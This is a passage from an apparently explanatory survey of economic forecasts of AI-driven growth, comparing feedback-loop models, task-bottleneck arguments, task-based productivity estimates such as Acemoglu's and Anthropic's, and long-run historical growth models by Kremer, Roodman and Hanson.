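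Nobody has measured that effect directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff now report that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold. At that strength, each improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement a little over half as large, so the loop adds to progress but cannot sustain an acceleration on its own. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop appears to be getting stronger.

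The 9% figure may be too high, because engineers' work is only one input to research, and Cunningham and colleagues say the reported fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It may also be too low, because it is an average over the whole period, and the newest models may add more per point than the early ones did.

The threshold is just as uncertain. One estimate in the paper has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research effort has still only tripled, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough on the staff's figures. But if Claude has only doubled productivity, the gain is about 4% a point, below either threshold. Two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note from METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI capabilities. They say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

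The speed of progress does not reliably indicate how strong the feedback loop is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also compares the strength of the feedback with the rising difficulty of research. In its basic model, better researchers can speed up progress without making it self-sustaining, and a self-sustaining loop can start before anyone notices progress speeding up. Companies that share their improvements can create a self-sustaining loop across the industry even if no company has one of its own.

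*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that capability cannot approach infinity at a fixed date unless the time needed to go around the loop quickly shrinks towards zero. For example, if developing a new model always took at least a month, capability could grow by a larger factor every month without becoming infinite on any date. This would still be faster than exponential growth, so the argument rules out only the most extreme outcome.

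A self-sustaining loop inside AI companies might also do little for GDP. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that other industries need. AI may improve fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making software run faster, while improving slowly at messier work. Some of the narrow gains are also limited. If software runs at half the speed the hardware allows, AI can only double its speed before it has to find something else to improve.

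### Tasks that machines cannot do

The growth calculations so far have assumed that AI can do everything the economy needs. If some tasks are left to people, the results change by an amount that depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another.

With an elasticity of 0.5 and tasks of equal importance, output is 1 divided by the average of (1 ÷ amount done) across all tasks. If every task is done in an amount of 1, output is 1. Suppose AI makes 80% of tasks free and unlimited, while the other 20% are still done in an amount of 1. The unlimited tasks add nothing to the average and the others contribute 0.2, so output is 1 ÷ 0.2, or only five times what it was before.

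This assumes that people whose work is automated stop working. If they retrain and move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has five times as many workers, and output rises 25-fold.

| Elasticity of substitution | 80% of tasks free, displaced workers idle | 80% free, workers move | 90% free, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 1/3 | 2.2 | 11 | 32 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 25 | 100 |
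| 2/3 | 25 | 125 | 1,000 |

These are multiples of today's output, so the growth rate depends on how long the change takes. A 25-fold rise is growth of about 31% a year if it takes 12 years, but less than 7% a year if it takes 50. Using the calculation in which workers move, Erdil and Besiroglu argue that explosive growth could happen even with important bottlenecks, though only for a while. They cite elasticity estimates from 0.45 to 0.87, but those are for capital and labour, and the elasticity between individual tasks may be different.

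Erdil and Besiroglu also warn that AI labour would be limited in practice. If AI increased the work done on every task tenfold, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most, far fewer than the number of people with jobs.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built the model that economists most often cite on AI and bottlenecks. It assumes that tasks complement one another and that machines gradually take over more of them, at a pace the model takes as given. Clancy gave a simplified version in the Asterisk debate. Inventing new technology takes a huge number of tasks, none of which can be skipped, and every task takes 1% more hours each year because discoveries get harder. If automation frees 1% of the workforce each year for the remaining tasks,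 this exactly offsets the rising difficulty, and growth stays at 2%. The model can therefore explain why a century of automation did not make growth accelerate. In the model, growth becomes explosive only if automation becomes much faster or covers every task, including research.

The pattern of automation matters as well as its average speed. The following examples again assume an elasticity of 0.5 and that displaced workers move to other tasks, and they ignore the rising difficulty of research. If AI automates 1% of the *remaining* tasks each year, growth is 2% a year for ever, because some tasks always remain. If AI automates 1% of *today's* tasks each year, every task is automated within a century. Growth is 2% at first, 4% when half the tasks are automated, 11% at four-fifths and 23% at nine-tenths. After ten years the two economies grow at 2.0% and 2.3%, which would be very hard to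 tell apart in the statistics. Bottlenecks can therefore hold growth down for decades before a boom that comes when AI automates the last of them.

Jones and Tonetti's model, which gives two very different forecasts for this century, works in a similar way. Weak links slow growth in the model because it assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks well below 1. The scarcest task therefore limits total output, which stays finite even with an infinite amount of everything else.

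Jones and Tonetti base their model on the history of American industry. Firms hand a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch does not raise productivity at first. Productivity rises later because machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the same kinds of work. If American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. This suggests that growth has depended mostly on automating new tasks.

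The weakest part of this history is the record of which tasks machines took over and when. Jones and Tonetti got it by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call the measurement "heroic". Their model also has a fixed list of tasks, so new inventions can only be new ways of doing old tasks, as when a tractor replaces an ox and a plough. They explored a version in which new products bring new tasks. They say it makes many of the same predictions but is much more complicated, so they left it for later work.

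### Where the computing power comes from

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work if it has enough computing power. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, divides work into bottlenecks, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, and supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy and running logistics are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality, crafts and literature may be supplementary. He proves that the economy eventually automates every bottleneck, after which people may still do some supplementary work without slowing growth. If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

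output = constant × (computing power + computing power needed to replace the human workforce)

The second term is limited, so in the long run output grows exactly as fast as computing power. If AI also does research, growth is higher:

growth of output = growth of computing power × (1 + 1/φ)

Here φ again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If 1/φ is 0.32, to match the figure from Bloom and colleagues, output grows by about 13% a year when computing power grows by 10%.

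Restrepo finds no runaway acceleration, even though AI in his model does all the bottleneck work in both production and research. This is because he assumes that computing power grows at a rate set outside the model. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, by contrast, a richer economy builds more chips, which raise output further. Steady growth in Restrepo's model could still be fast. If computing power grew by 40% a year, output would too, which would count as explosive growth under the usual definition.

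Computing power would also have to grow enormously before it could replace the human workforce. Restrepo puts the world's present capacity at 10^21 FLOP per second and the capacity of a brain at 10^16 to 10^18. By these figures, all the world's computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Erdil and Besiroglu's upper limit is far higher, at 100 million workers, which shows that the amount of computing needed to replace a person is very uncertain.

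In Restrepo's model, wages stay positive because a person who works saves scarce computing power. Total wages are higher than before AGI if only computing power and human skill are scarce. But wages stop rising with output, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. During the transition, people move out of automated work gradually if the software for a job is ready long before there is enough computing power to run it cheaply. If computing power is plentiful and the software arrives suddenly, some workers' wages drop abruptly.

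Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how the economy would pay for the computing power AI needs. Investment in chips, data centres and research increases the supply of computing power, which automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The key assumption is that how much computing power is used to train and run AI determines which tasks it can do. Bottlenecks and the cost of expanding production quickly slow growth in the model. Users can change the assumptions in an online version, including how much computing power full automation requires.

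In *GATE*, an imaginary planner decides how much to invest to make consumption as valuable as possible over time. By default, the planner knows how automation will unfold. Real investors don't, and they receive only part of the benefit of what they pay for, so they would probably invest less. Optional settings allow for both problems. Epoch AI lists other simplifications, including that the model leaves out training data and uses the same rule for automating manual and office work. Using the same rule is an especially important simplification because a shortage of robots could leave many physical tasks to people even after AI can do most desk jobs.

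### Objections to explosive growth

Clancy and Besiroglu argued about how many of these tasks would remain, and for how long. Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks", with regulation holding back some industries and slow experiments or scarce materials holding back others. He did not claim that any single obstacle could stop explosive growth by itself.

In the Asterisk debate, Clancy listed regulations that would slow AI even if it worked perfectly. Carmakers usually have to sell through dealers, builders need planning permission, new drugs need clinical trials, and doctors, lawyers and plumbers need licences. He expected governments to update these rules eventually, but only as fast as democratic politics allows.

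Besiroglu replied that the cost of training an AI system of a given ability was falling by about 60% a year. A system that cost $100 million to train would cost about $10,000 ten years later, and enforcing a ban would take unprecedented surveillance. The possible profits would also give governments and companies strong reasons to remove restrictions. Erdil and Besiroglu add that England banned the export of textile and other machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints until the government gave up in the 1840s.

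This is a good argument that no country could keep AI to itself or suppress it for long, but it is a weaker response to Clancy's examples. Cheap training doesn't help anyone get planning permission, and it is hard to evade restrictions on something as large as a power station. Local opposition already affects the AI industry's own buildings. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

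**Energy and land.** Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and that built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. They conclude that, even without gains in efficiency, the economy could grow about a hundredfold before it ran out of either. Growing that much at 30% a year would take more than 17 years.

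The calculation shows that there is room for a long period of explosive growth, but it doesn't show that anyone could build the solar farms and power lines in time. Erdil and Besiroglu respond that China sustained growth of around 10% a year for a long period and reached about 15% in its best years. Explosive growth requires twice that peak rate, but they think AI could help with the building. However, China was adopting technology that other countries had already developed, so its growth is weaker evidence about an economy that has to invent as it builds.

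**Physical experiments.** Clancy doubted that faster thinking would speed up research in proportion, because crops take time to grow and diseases to progress. Besiroglu suggested in the Asterisk debate that researchers could run many experiments at once. For example, they could launch a hundred rocket designs together instead of launching one, studying the failure and trying again a year later. AI could also design more informative experiments and replace others with simulations. Clancy called these answers speculative.

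Running experiments in parallel would probably help most where the main delay comes from having many designs to test, and least where an experiment has to measure a long-term effect. A trial of whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years takes ten years, no matter how many patients take part, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the result. Such waits would slow medicine more than software, and how much they would slow the whole economy depends on how many industries are like medicine.

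**Work that people keep for themselves.** Some people may keep paying for human teachers and musicians, and Clancy also mentioned politicians and judges. Besiroglu argued that a few such jobs would not be enough to prevent explosive growth. He thought about 25% of tasks would have to remain beyond AI's reach, and that even then output could rise 10- to 100-fold. If displaced workers can move and the elasticity is 0.5, the formula behind the table above gives a 16-fold rise, which is within his range. With an elasticity of one-third, the rise would be eightfold, which would not be explosive growth if it took several decades.

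In Restrepo's terms, such jobs would not slow growth if they were supplementary. He also doubts that many parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. Clancy, though, expected goods and services from the industries where AI works best to become so cheap that those industries make up only a small part of GDP. Spending would shift towards the industries AI has improved least, so their slow growth would have more effect on overall growth.

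**The record of past automation.** Clancy's broadest objection was that machines had taken over the work of dockers, assembly-line workers and human computers, yet economic growth had stayed at about 2%. Rising wages had always given companies a reason to automate whatever remained. Besiroglu replied that each earlier machine did one narrow job and forced firms to reorganise around it, while a single general AI could take over many tasks at once. He expected computing power to go from enough to automate 20% of tasks to enough for 90% in only a few decades. Clancy noted that the computing power used in AI had already grown about 100-million-fold in a decade without any visible effect on growth.

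In June 2023 Clancy put the chance of explosive growth lasting a decade or more at 10 to 20% if AI could do most or all human tasks, and Besiroglu put it at 65%. Besiroglu also gave an 80% chance that such AI would arrive this century. Multiplying his two figures gives 52%, close to the "about even" odds that Erdil and Besiroglu gave in their review for widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100. They rate each of the main objections as unlikely or very unlikely to prevent such growth, but warn against treating the objections as independent, since several depend on the same uncertain elasticity of substitution.

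## Estimates built up from the tasks AI can do now

Economists can estimate AI's economic effect from what it can already do, without guessing when machines will do everything. They list the tasks that make up existing jobs, estimate how many of them AI can help with and how much it saves on each, and add up the savings. Both the best-known low forecast and some much higher ones come from this method.

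The method relies on a result that economists call Hulten's theorem. If a task accounts for 1% of the economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, total productivity rises by about 0.1%, because the same output now takes 0.1% fewer resources. For all the tasks that AI affects,

gain in TFP = share of GDP in tasks AI can affect × share of those worth automating × labour cost saved × labour's share of the cost

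The last term is there because AI in these calculations saves workers' time and leaves the cost of buildings and machines alone.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu circulated his estimate in the spring of 2024 and published it in 2025. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, set out the four numbers behind the first version:

19.9% × 23% × 27% × 57% = 0.70%

The 19.9% is based on work by Eloundou and colleagues, first released in 2023, which rated the tasks in American jobs by how much of each a language model could do. The 23% is from a 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They calculated that, at current costs, American firms would save money by automating only 23% of the visual tasks that AI could take over. Acemoglu applied the same share to AI in general. The 27% is the average of two experiments from 2023, in which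 AI made professional writers 40% more productive and customer service staff 14% more productive. Labour accounts for 57% of the cost of the exposed tasks.

Multiplying the first two numbers gives 4.6% of the economy's tasks. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a table of published estimates, lists the same share for Acemoglu. Multiplying the other two gives an average saving of about 15%. The final version of *The simple macroeconomics of AI* has a slightly lower total, 0.66%, which implies an average saving of a little over 14%.

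Acemoglu then reduced the total again because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, whereas many other tasks depend on context and have no objective measure of success to learn from. This lowered the first draft's estimate to less than 0.55% over ten years, the figure he still used in 2026.

All these inputs describe AI as it was in 2023 or early 2024. The writing experiment, for instance, used ChatGPT-3.5. A ten-year projection based on these inputs assumes that AI will not become able to do many more tasks, or save much more on each.

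### Larger results from the same method

Part of the difference between the estimates comes from how researchers read the same ratings, not from newer AI. Alexander Arnon of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, used the same ratings as Acemoglu and found twice as much of the economy exposed. He explains the difference in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025). The ratings, by Eloundou and colleagues, sort tasks into five groups and give the middle group, where AI could do 50 to 90% of the work, a score of 0.5. Acemoglu read the score as "AI can do half" and left the group out, because he counted only tasks where AI could do more than half. Arnon included it at 70%, the middle of its range. He also counted the next group, where AI could do 90 to 99% of the work, at 95%, while Acemoglu had used 75%. Together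 these changes raised the exposed share to 40%. Arnon's reading seems better because it follows the original definitions of the groups.

Arnon kept the 23% and started with a labour saving of 25%. Combined with Acemoglu's labour share, these figures imply that productivity would rise by 1.3% once every firm had adopted AI. Arnon also assumes that the saving rises to 40% over the coming decades, that the affected share of GDP grows from just under 10% to about 15%, and that firms adopt AI along a curve based on earlier technologies. Under these assumptions, productivity is 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075. AI's contribution to growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and falls to almost nothing after adoption levels off.

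Aghion and Bunel changed three of Acemoglu's four inputs:

60% × 50% × 40% × 57% = 6.8%

This works out at 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's figure, although no single input is much more than three times his. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from a study that measured exposure by the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks. It is probably the weakest of their three inputs, since AI may have abilities that a job requires and still be unable to do much of the work. They raised the profitable share to 50% because the price of computing was falling by about 22% a year, which would make many more tasks worth automating within a decade. This is a fair correction to Acemoglu's fixed 23%, but it assumes that firms automate a task as soon as doing so is profitable. For the 40%, they used the later, larger gain in customer service and added an experiment in which programmers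 worked 56% faster. Acemoglu had left that experiment out because its task was too narrow. Their estimates ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, depending on which studies they used.

*Miracle or Myth*, an OECD paper by Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), estimates industry by industry that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth over ten years. The estimate counts the direct gain in each industry and the benefit to its customers, as when cheaper accounting lowers a builder's costs. It then subtracts for the Baumol effect, the shift Clancy expected in spending towards industries that improve slowly. For example, if AI halves the cost of services that make up 30% of spending, and people buy no more of them, those services fall to 18% of spending, so a second halving would do less for the whole economy. The paper also finds that the gains would be larger if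 AI worked with robots, because manual industries would benefit too.

Later estimates by the same team are higher. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI could raise growth in labour productivity, or output per hour of work, by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year in countries such as the United States and Britain. Several other G7 countries would gain up to 50% less, since they have smaller finance and technology industries and may adopt AI more slowly. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) recalculates the gain across 65 American industries and finds that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth.

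### Estimates from conversations with Claude

Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains*, published in November 2025, uses 100,000 conversations people had with its AI model, Claude. Researchers had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about an hour and a half without AI, and that AI reduced the time needed by about 80%. The researchers matched the conversations to a standard list of the tasks in each occupation, and Claude estimated how workers divide their time among those tasks. The researchers then weighted the savings by wages and assumed no gain for tasks that did not appear in the conversations.

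Anthropic estimates that if the whole economy adopted AI over ten years and the models never improved, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year and total factor productivity by about 1.1%. Labour productivity rises more because firms that become more productive also invest more.

Claude's estimate of an 80% saving is much larger than the savings found in experiments. Anthropic lists controlled trials with savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and one in which AI slowed people down. Some of those trials used older models. But Claude's estimate also leaves out any time people spend checking and correcting the result, because Claude sees only the conversation. People probably also bring Claude the instances of a task where they expect it to help most. When the researchers tested Claude on software jobs with recorded completion times, its estimates were only slightly less accurate than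 the developers' own (a rank correlation of 0.44, against 0.50). That test supports Claude's estimates of how long work takes, at least in software, but it didn't measure how much time AI saves.

In January 2026 Anthropic repeated the exercise with a million conversations and multiplied each time saving by Claude's success rate at the task. This lowered the estimated gain in labour productivity from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2, or to 1.0 for companies that connect Claude directly to their own software. The report also discusses bottlenecks, which would lower the estimate further. For example, a teacher who plans lessons faster still spends as long in the classroom.

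The table puts the main estimates on one scale. Anthropic's revised figures are for labour productivity, so the last row shows them multiplied by 0.6, the ratio of its two original estimates.

| Estimate | Inputs | Horizon | Added TFP growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* | 4.6% of tasks, about 14% saved on each | 10 years | 0.07 |
| Arnon | 40% exposed, 23% of that worth automating, 25% of labour cost saved (rising) | 2025 to 2035 | 0.15 |
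| Aghion and Bunel | 60% exposed, 50% of that worth automating, 40% of labour cost saved | 10 years | 0.68 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024 | Exposure by industry, several adoption scenarios | 10 years | 0.25 to 0.6 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2026 | The same approach for 65 American industries | 10 years | Up to 0.9 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Tasks seen in Claude conversations, about 80% of time saved, full adoption | 10 years | 1.1 |
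| Anthropic, 2026 | The same, allowing for failed tasks | 10 years | 0.6 to 0.7 |

Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, gets a similar answer by projecting from investment in software, data and other intangible assets rather than by counting tasks. His central estimate, given in the abstract of a talk (MS2Discovery, *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation*), is that AI will add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in America and about 0.3 points in Europe.

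### What higher inputs would give

All of these estimates depend on inputs that could change within a few years. Suppose AI could affect half of the economy's tasks, 60% of those were worth automating, and the cost of each fell by 40%:

50% × 60% × 40% = 12%

This total is 18 times Acemoglu's and, spread over a decade, comes to about 1.1% a year. American growth would rise from 2% to a little over 3%, a remarkable change by historical standards. However, the calculation assumes that AI cuts the whole cost of a task by 40%. If it cuts only the labour cost by 40%, multiplying by the labour share of 57% reduces the total to 6.8%. Aghion and Bunel get the same result because they use the same inputs with the 50% and 60% swapped, which doesn't change the product.

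Even setting every input to 100% would only double TFP. Over ten years, that is growth of about 7% a year, or roughly 12% once investment had caught up. Output would much more than double if the cost of producing everything really fell to zero, but this formula cannot produce explosive growth in a decade under any assumptions about AI. A low estimate from it is therefore not evidence against explosive growth.

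### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives that strange answer because it is a first-order approximation that treats each saving as too small to change the rest of the economy. The error is small for Acemoglu's inputs. When 4.6% of tasks become 15% cheaper, the formula gives 0.69%, and an exact calculation gives between 0.69% and 0.75%, depending on how easily one task can replace another. But if 30% of tasks became 80% cheaper, the formula would give 24%, while the exact gain would be 32% with tasks needed in fixed proportions, 44% with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and 62% with an elasticity of 1.

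Anthropic's researchers avoid the approximation by adding up the logarithms of the speedups, which is exact when the elasticity is 1. An elasticity of 1 implies no serious bottlenecks, so assuming it tends to produce a high estimate. Using logarithms makes a large difference when the time savings are as large as theirs. A task that takes 80% less time is done five times as fast, and the natural logarithm of 5 is 1.6, twice the 0.8 that Acemoglu's formula would use.

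TFP also leaves out capital accumulation, though economists can add an allowance for it. If productivity rises by 0.66%, firms find it worthwhile to invest more. Dividing the 0.66% by the labour share of 57% accounts for this investment and gives a rise in GDP of about 1.2%, within Acemoglu's own range of 1 to 1.5%. The allowance assumes that the number of workers stays the same, so it cannot represent the machine workers in models of full automation, whose number grows with investment.

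Estimates based on a list of today's tasks leave out work that nobody does yet. Arnon says his projection omits new products, new tasks and changes in quality, which AI could improve or worsen, among other things. Firms may also reorganise around AI instead of doing the old tasks faster. Anthropic points out that the biggest gains from electricity and computing came from that kind of reorganisation, and that its method cannot predict when firms will reorganise around AI.

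Research is probably the most important omission. Savings on existing tasks raise growth only until firms have finished adopting AI, but faster research could raise it permanently. Aghion and Bunel therefore say their 0.68 points may be a lower bound, although they don't try to estimate the effect on research. Even if an AI system suggests millions of new materials, scientists still have to test them in a laboratory. Aghion and Bunel also say their figure could be too high, because a few large companies control the data and computing power that AI needs and could keep out newer firms.

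### The case for counting tasks

The task method uses quantities that people can measure, whereas the growth models in the previous section depend on unobserved ones, such as the cost of an AI that could do any job. A reader who doubts a task-based result can therefore see which number to dispute. This is how Arnon found why Acemoglu's exposure figure was low, and Anthropic cut its own estimate by a third or more when it had data on failures. Some of the inputs still come from other settings, especially the 23% from computer vision.

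The method works best for estimating what AI can add without improving much. On the evidence so far, 0.07 points a year is too low, because it leaves out a large group of tasks that AI can mostly do and assumes that automation never gets cheaper. A figure between 0.15 and 0.9 points seems more reasonable, and where it falls in that range depends in large part on how quickly AI is adopted. For American growth to reach 5% by 2035, AI would have to become far more capable than the systems in these studies or speed up research a great deal.

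## What economic history supports

American growth of 5% a year would be a sharp break from the 150-year record of about 2% growth in income per person. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the economist David Roodman calculates an average of 1.7% since 1820. Over ten thousand years, however, the growth rate of the world economy has risen from almost nothing to a few per cent a year. If that longer trend continued, growth would become explosive within decades rather than staying near 2%, as it would if the American trend continued.

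### The steady record and Karpathy's argument

Economists have no simple explanation for the steadiness, so it is hard to know what would end it. Semi-endogenous growth theory attributes the steadiness to population growth, but Roodman notes that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept rising at about the same pace. A growing share of workers going into research may have made up the difference, though that share can't rise forever.

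The record also concerns income per person, not total output. Total output grows at roughly the sum of the growth rates of population and income per person. If income per person had grown by exactly 1.7% a year throughout, slower population growth would have reduced total American growth from about 4.6% in the 1820s to 2.4% in the 2010s.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, expects GDP to keep growing at 2% a year as AI spreads. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in the GDP figures and couldn't find it. The first iPhone had no App Store, its features arrived over years, and people took it up gradually, so its effects blended into the existing GDP curve. Karpathy thinks AI's effects will blend in too, because AI is still a kind of computer program. He doesn't think using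 AI to build better AI will change this, since engineers have long used compilers and search engines to build better software.

Patel objected that true AGI would be labour itself. Billions of additional capable minds could invent products, start companies and work out for themselves where they were useful, as a skilled immigrant does. He pointed out that Hong Kong and Shenzhen grew by more than 10% a year for decades when they had plenty of people ready to use new resources. He added that the Industrial Revolution raised growth from about 0.2% to 2%. Karpathy answered that computers were labour too, since they replaced people who did calculations for a living. He also distrusted the pre-industrial figures and saw no precedent for a sudden jump.

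The GDP record, like Jones's transistor counts, is weaker evidence about AGI than about tools that people operate. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a commentary on the interview, objects that Karpathy is partly denying the premise that AGI will exist. This objection seems fair, because when Patel pressed him, Karpathy predicted AI that would do some things and fail at others, which is a forecast about capability. Patel's examples of Hong Kong and Shenzhen are also weak, because both, like China as a whole, were catching up with richer economies.

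### Growth that speeds up

DeLong (2026), in *Econ 210a :: Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor*, estimates that technology improved by less than 3% a century before the year 200 and by 8% a century between 800 and 1600, compared with 2% a year today. Michael Kremer proposed the best-known explanation for this acceleration in his 1993 paper *Population Growth and Technological Change*, which is that more people have more ideas, those ideas improve technology, and better technology feeds a still larger population.

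The mathematics is short. Suppose that

output = technology × people^0.5 × land^0.5

and that land is fixed. In a poor farming society, population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence. If technology improves by 1%, the land can support 2% more people before that happens. Kremer also assumed that each person has the same chance of an invention that everyone can use, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. Together these assumptions give

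population growth rate = constant × population

Economists call this hyperbolic growth. If a population starts growing by 0.1% a year, it takes 500 years to double, then 250, then 125, and it becomes infinite after 1,000 years. Slate Star Codex's *1960* plots the doubling times of the world economy. For most of history, they fall along a line that reaches zero in the early 21st century. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and announced, apparently as a joke, that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

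Kremer had some evidence that did not depend on this curve. He compared regions that had no contact with one another for thousands of years and found that those with larger initial populations later had faster technological progress and population growth.

Roodman applied the idea to gross world product, the output of the whole world economy, from 10,000 BC to 2019. Leaving out random shocks and a small constant, his model is

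growth rate = s × (world output)^B

Growth is steady if B is 0, but if B is above 0, growth accelerates and output eventually becomes infinite. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by 46%. He added randomness to the model because plagues and wars affect everything that follows them, and he hoped this would make infinite output possible rather than certain. It remained almost certain in the model, with a median date of 2047. Other versions of the data on world output moved the date to between 2041 and 2060, and population figures alone gave 2175.

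Output can't become infinite, and *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) treats the date its model gives for this as a sign of instability. The time innovations take to spread rules out infinite output but not very fast growth. When Roodman added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the explosion in his model turned into a collapse.

He also points out that standard growth theory naturally produces accelerating growth. In an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, doubling all four quadruples output. There is twice as much labour, capital and skills, and the better technology makes each unit twice as productive. If investment then quadruples too, each input rises from 2 units to 6, and output rises ninefold, from 4 to 36. Conventional models avoid this by assuming that technology and population grow at fixed rates regardless of output.

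Roodman's model fits recent growth badly. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 exceeded more than 90% of the paths he simulated from earlier data, while growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts. The gap has probably widened since 2019. His smooth curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which implies that the world economy would grow by about 70% between 2019 and 2026. Growth of 3% a year, which is much closer to what happened, gives 23%.

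In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Robin Hanson describes the same history as three long periods of steady growth, or "growth modes", with rapid changes between them. He fits these modes to two million years of estimates.

| Growth mode | Time for the world economy to double | When it became the largest part |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
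| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |
| Next mode, if there is one | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | probably this century |

Farming grew about 250 times faster than hunting, and industry about 140 times faster than farming. Hanson also includes the earlier growth of animal brains, which was about 150 times slower than hunting. Dividing 6.3 years by these three factors gives the range of weeks in the last row. The date of the next mode is much less certain. If every mode lasts for a similar amount of total growth, the next one should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. A different way of counting gives 2067 or 2075.

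Hanson tested the approach on data up to 1900. It gave almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but dated the industrial mode's takeover to 2060 instead of 2020, so he trusts its growth rates more than its dates. Even the growth rate now looks doubtful. By his formula, the world economy should have been growing by about 5.7% a year in 2020, halfway through the change from farming to industry, and speeding up. By Roodman's figures, it doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing 3.7% a year. Hanson's data include an allowance for better products, but this adds only about 0.7 percentage points a year, a third of the gap.

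### What the ancient data can show

The evidence on whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps depends on estimates of how many people lived thousands of years ago. Kremer and Roodman both took many of these estimates from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." McEvedy and Jones defended their total for AD 1 partly on the grounds that it fitted the exponentially rising curve they thought population had followed. If researchers find a curve in these data, it may be there because McEvedy and Jones assumed it.

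In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He also examined archaeological datasets, including some that use radiocarbon dates to track population. He found almost no evidence that growth rates had been rising steadily before the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, and concluded that a single transition explains the record at least as well as a steady rise in growth rates does. Newer data also lowered one of the numbers in Kremer's model enough that the model might no longer predict hyperbolic growth.

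Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted much of this in a reply. Estimated growth is faster between AD 1 and 1500 than in the preceding ten thousand years, but a 50% error in the population estimate for AD 1 could explain the difference, and the real error may be larger. He still preferred continuous acceleration because growth clearly sped up after 1500, when the data are better, and because a model with three separate growth rates has more numbers to adjust, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong.

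In a reply posted under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman argued that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rises in exact proportion to the size of the economy (B = 1), although any B above 0 leads to an explosion. He agreed that the data are very bad and that growth may have accelerated in episodes, possibly all of them in the past. He had tested his own result by raising or lowering all the old estimates together, with larger changes for earlier dates, and the median date of the explosion moved only to 2043 or 2050. This test addresses errors that all run in the same direction, but it can't rule out errors that make a jump look like a smooth rise.

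Garfinkel's critique therefore seriously weakens any date derived from the ancient record, but does much less to weaken the claim that growth can change. Even on his reading, growth rose severalfold around the Industrial Revolution. A jump in growth would also give less warning than a smooth acceleration. Christiano gave the example of an automated sector that doubles every year or two. Once it made up a tenth of the economy, it would add about 5 percentage points to growth, and a year or two later about 10. By the same arithmetic, it would have added only about half a point at 1% of the economy, which is easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations.

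### Why the acceleration stopped

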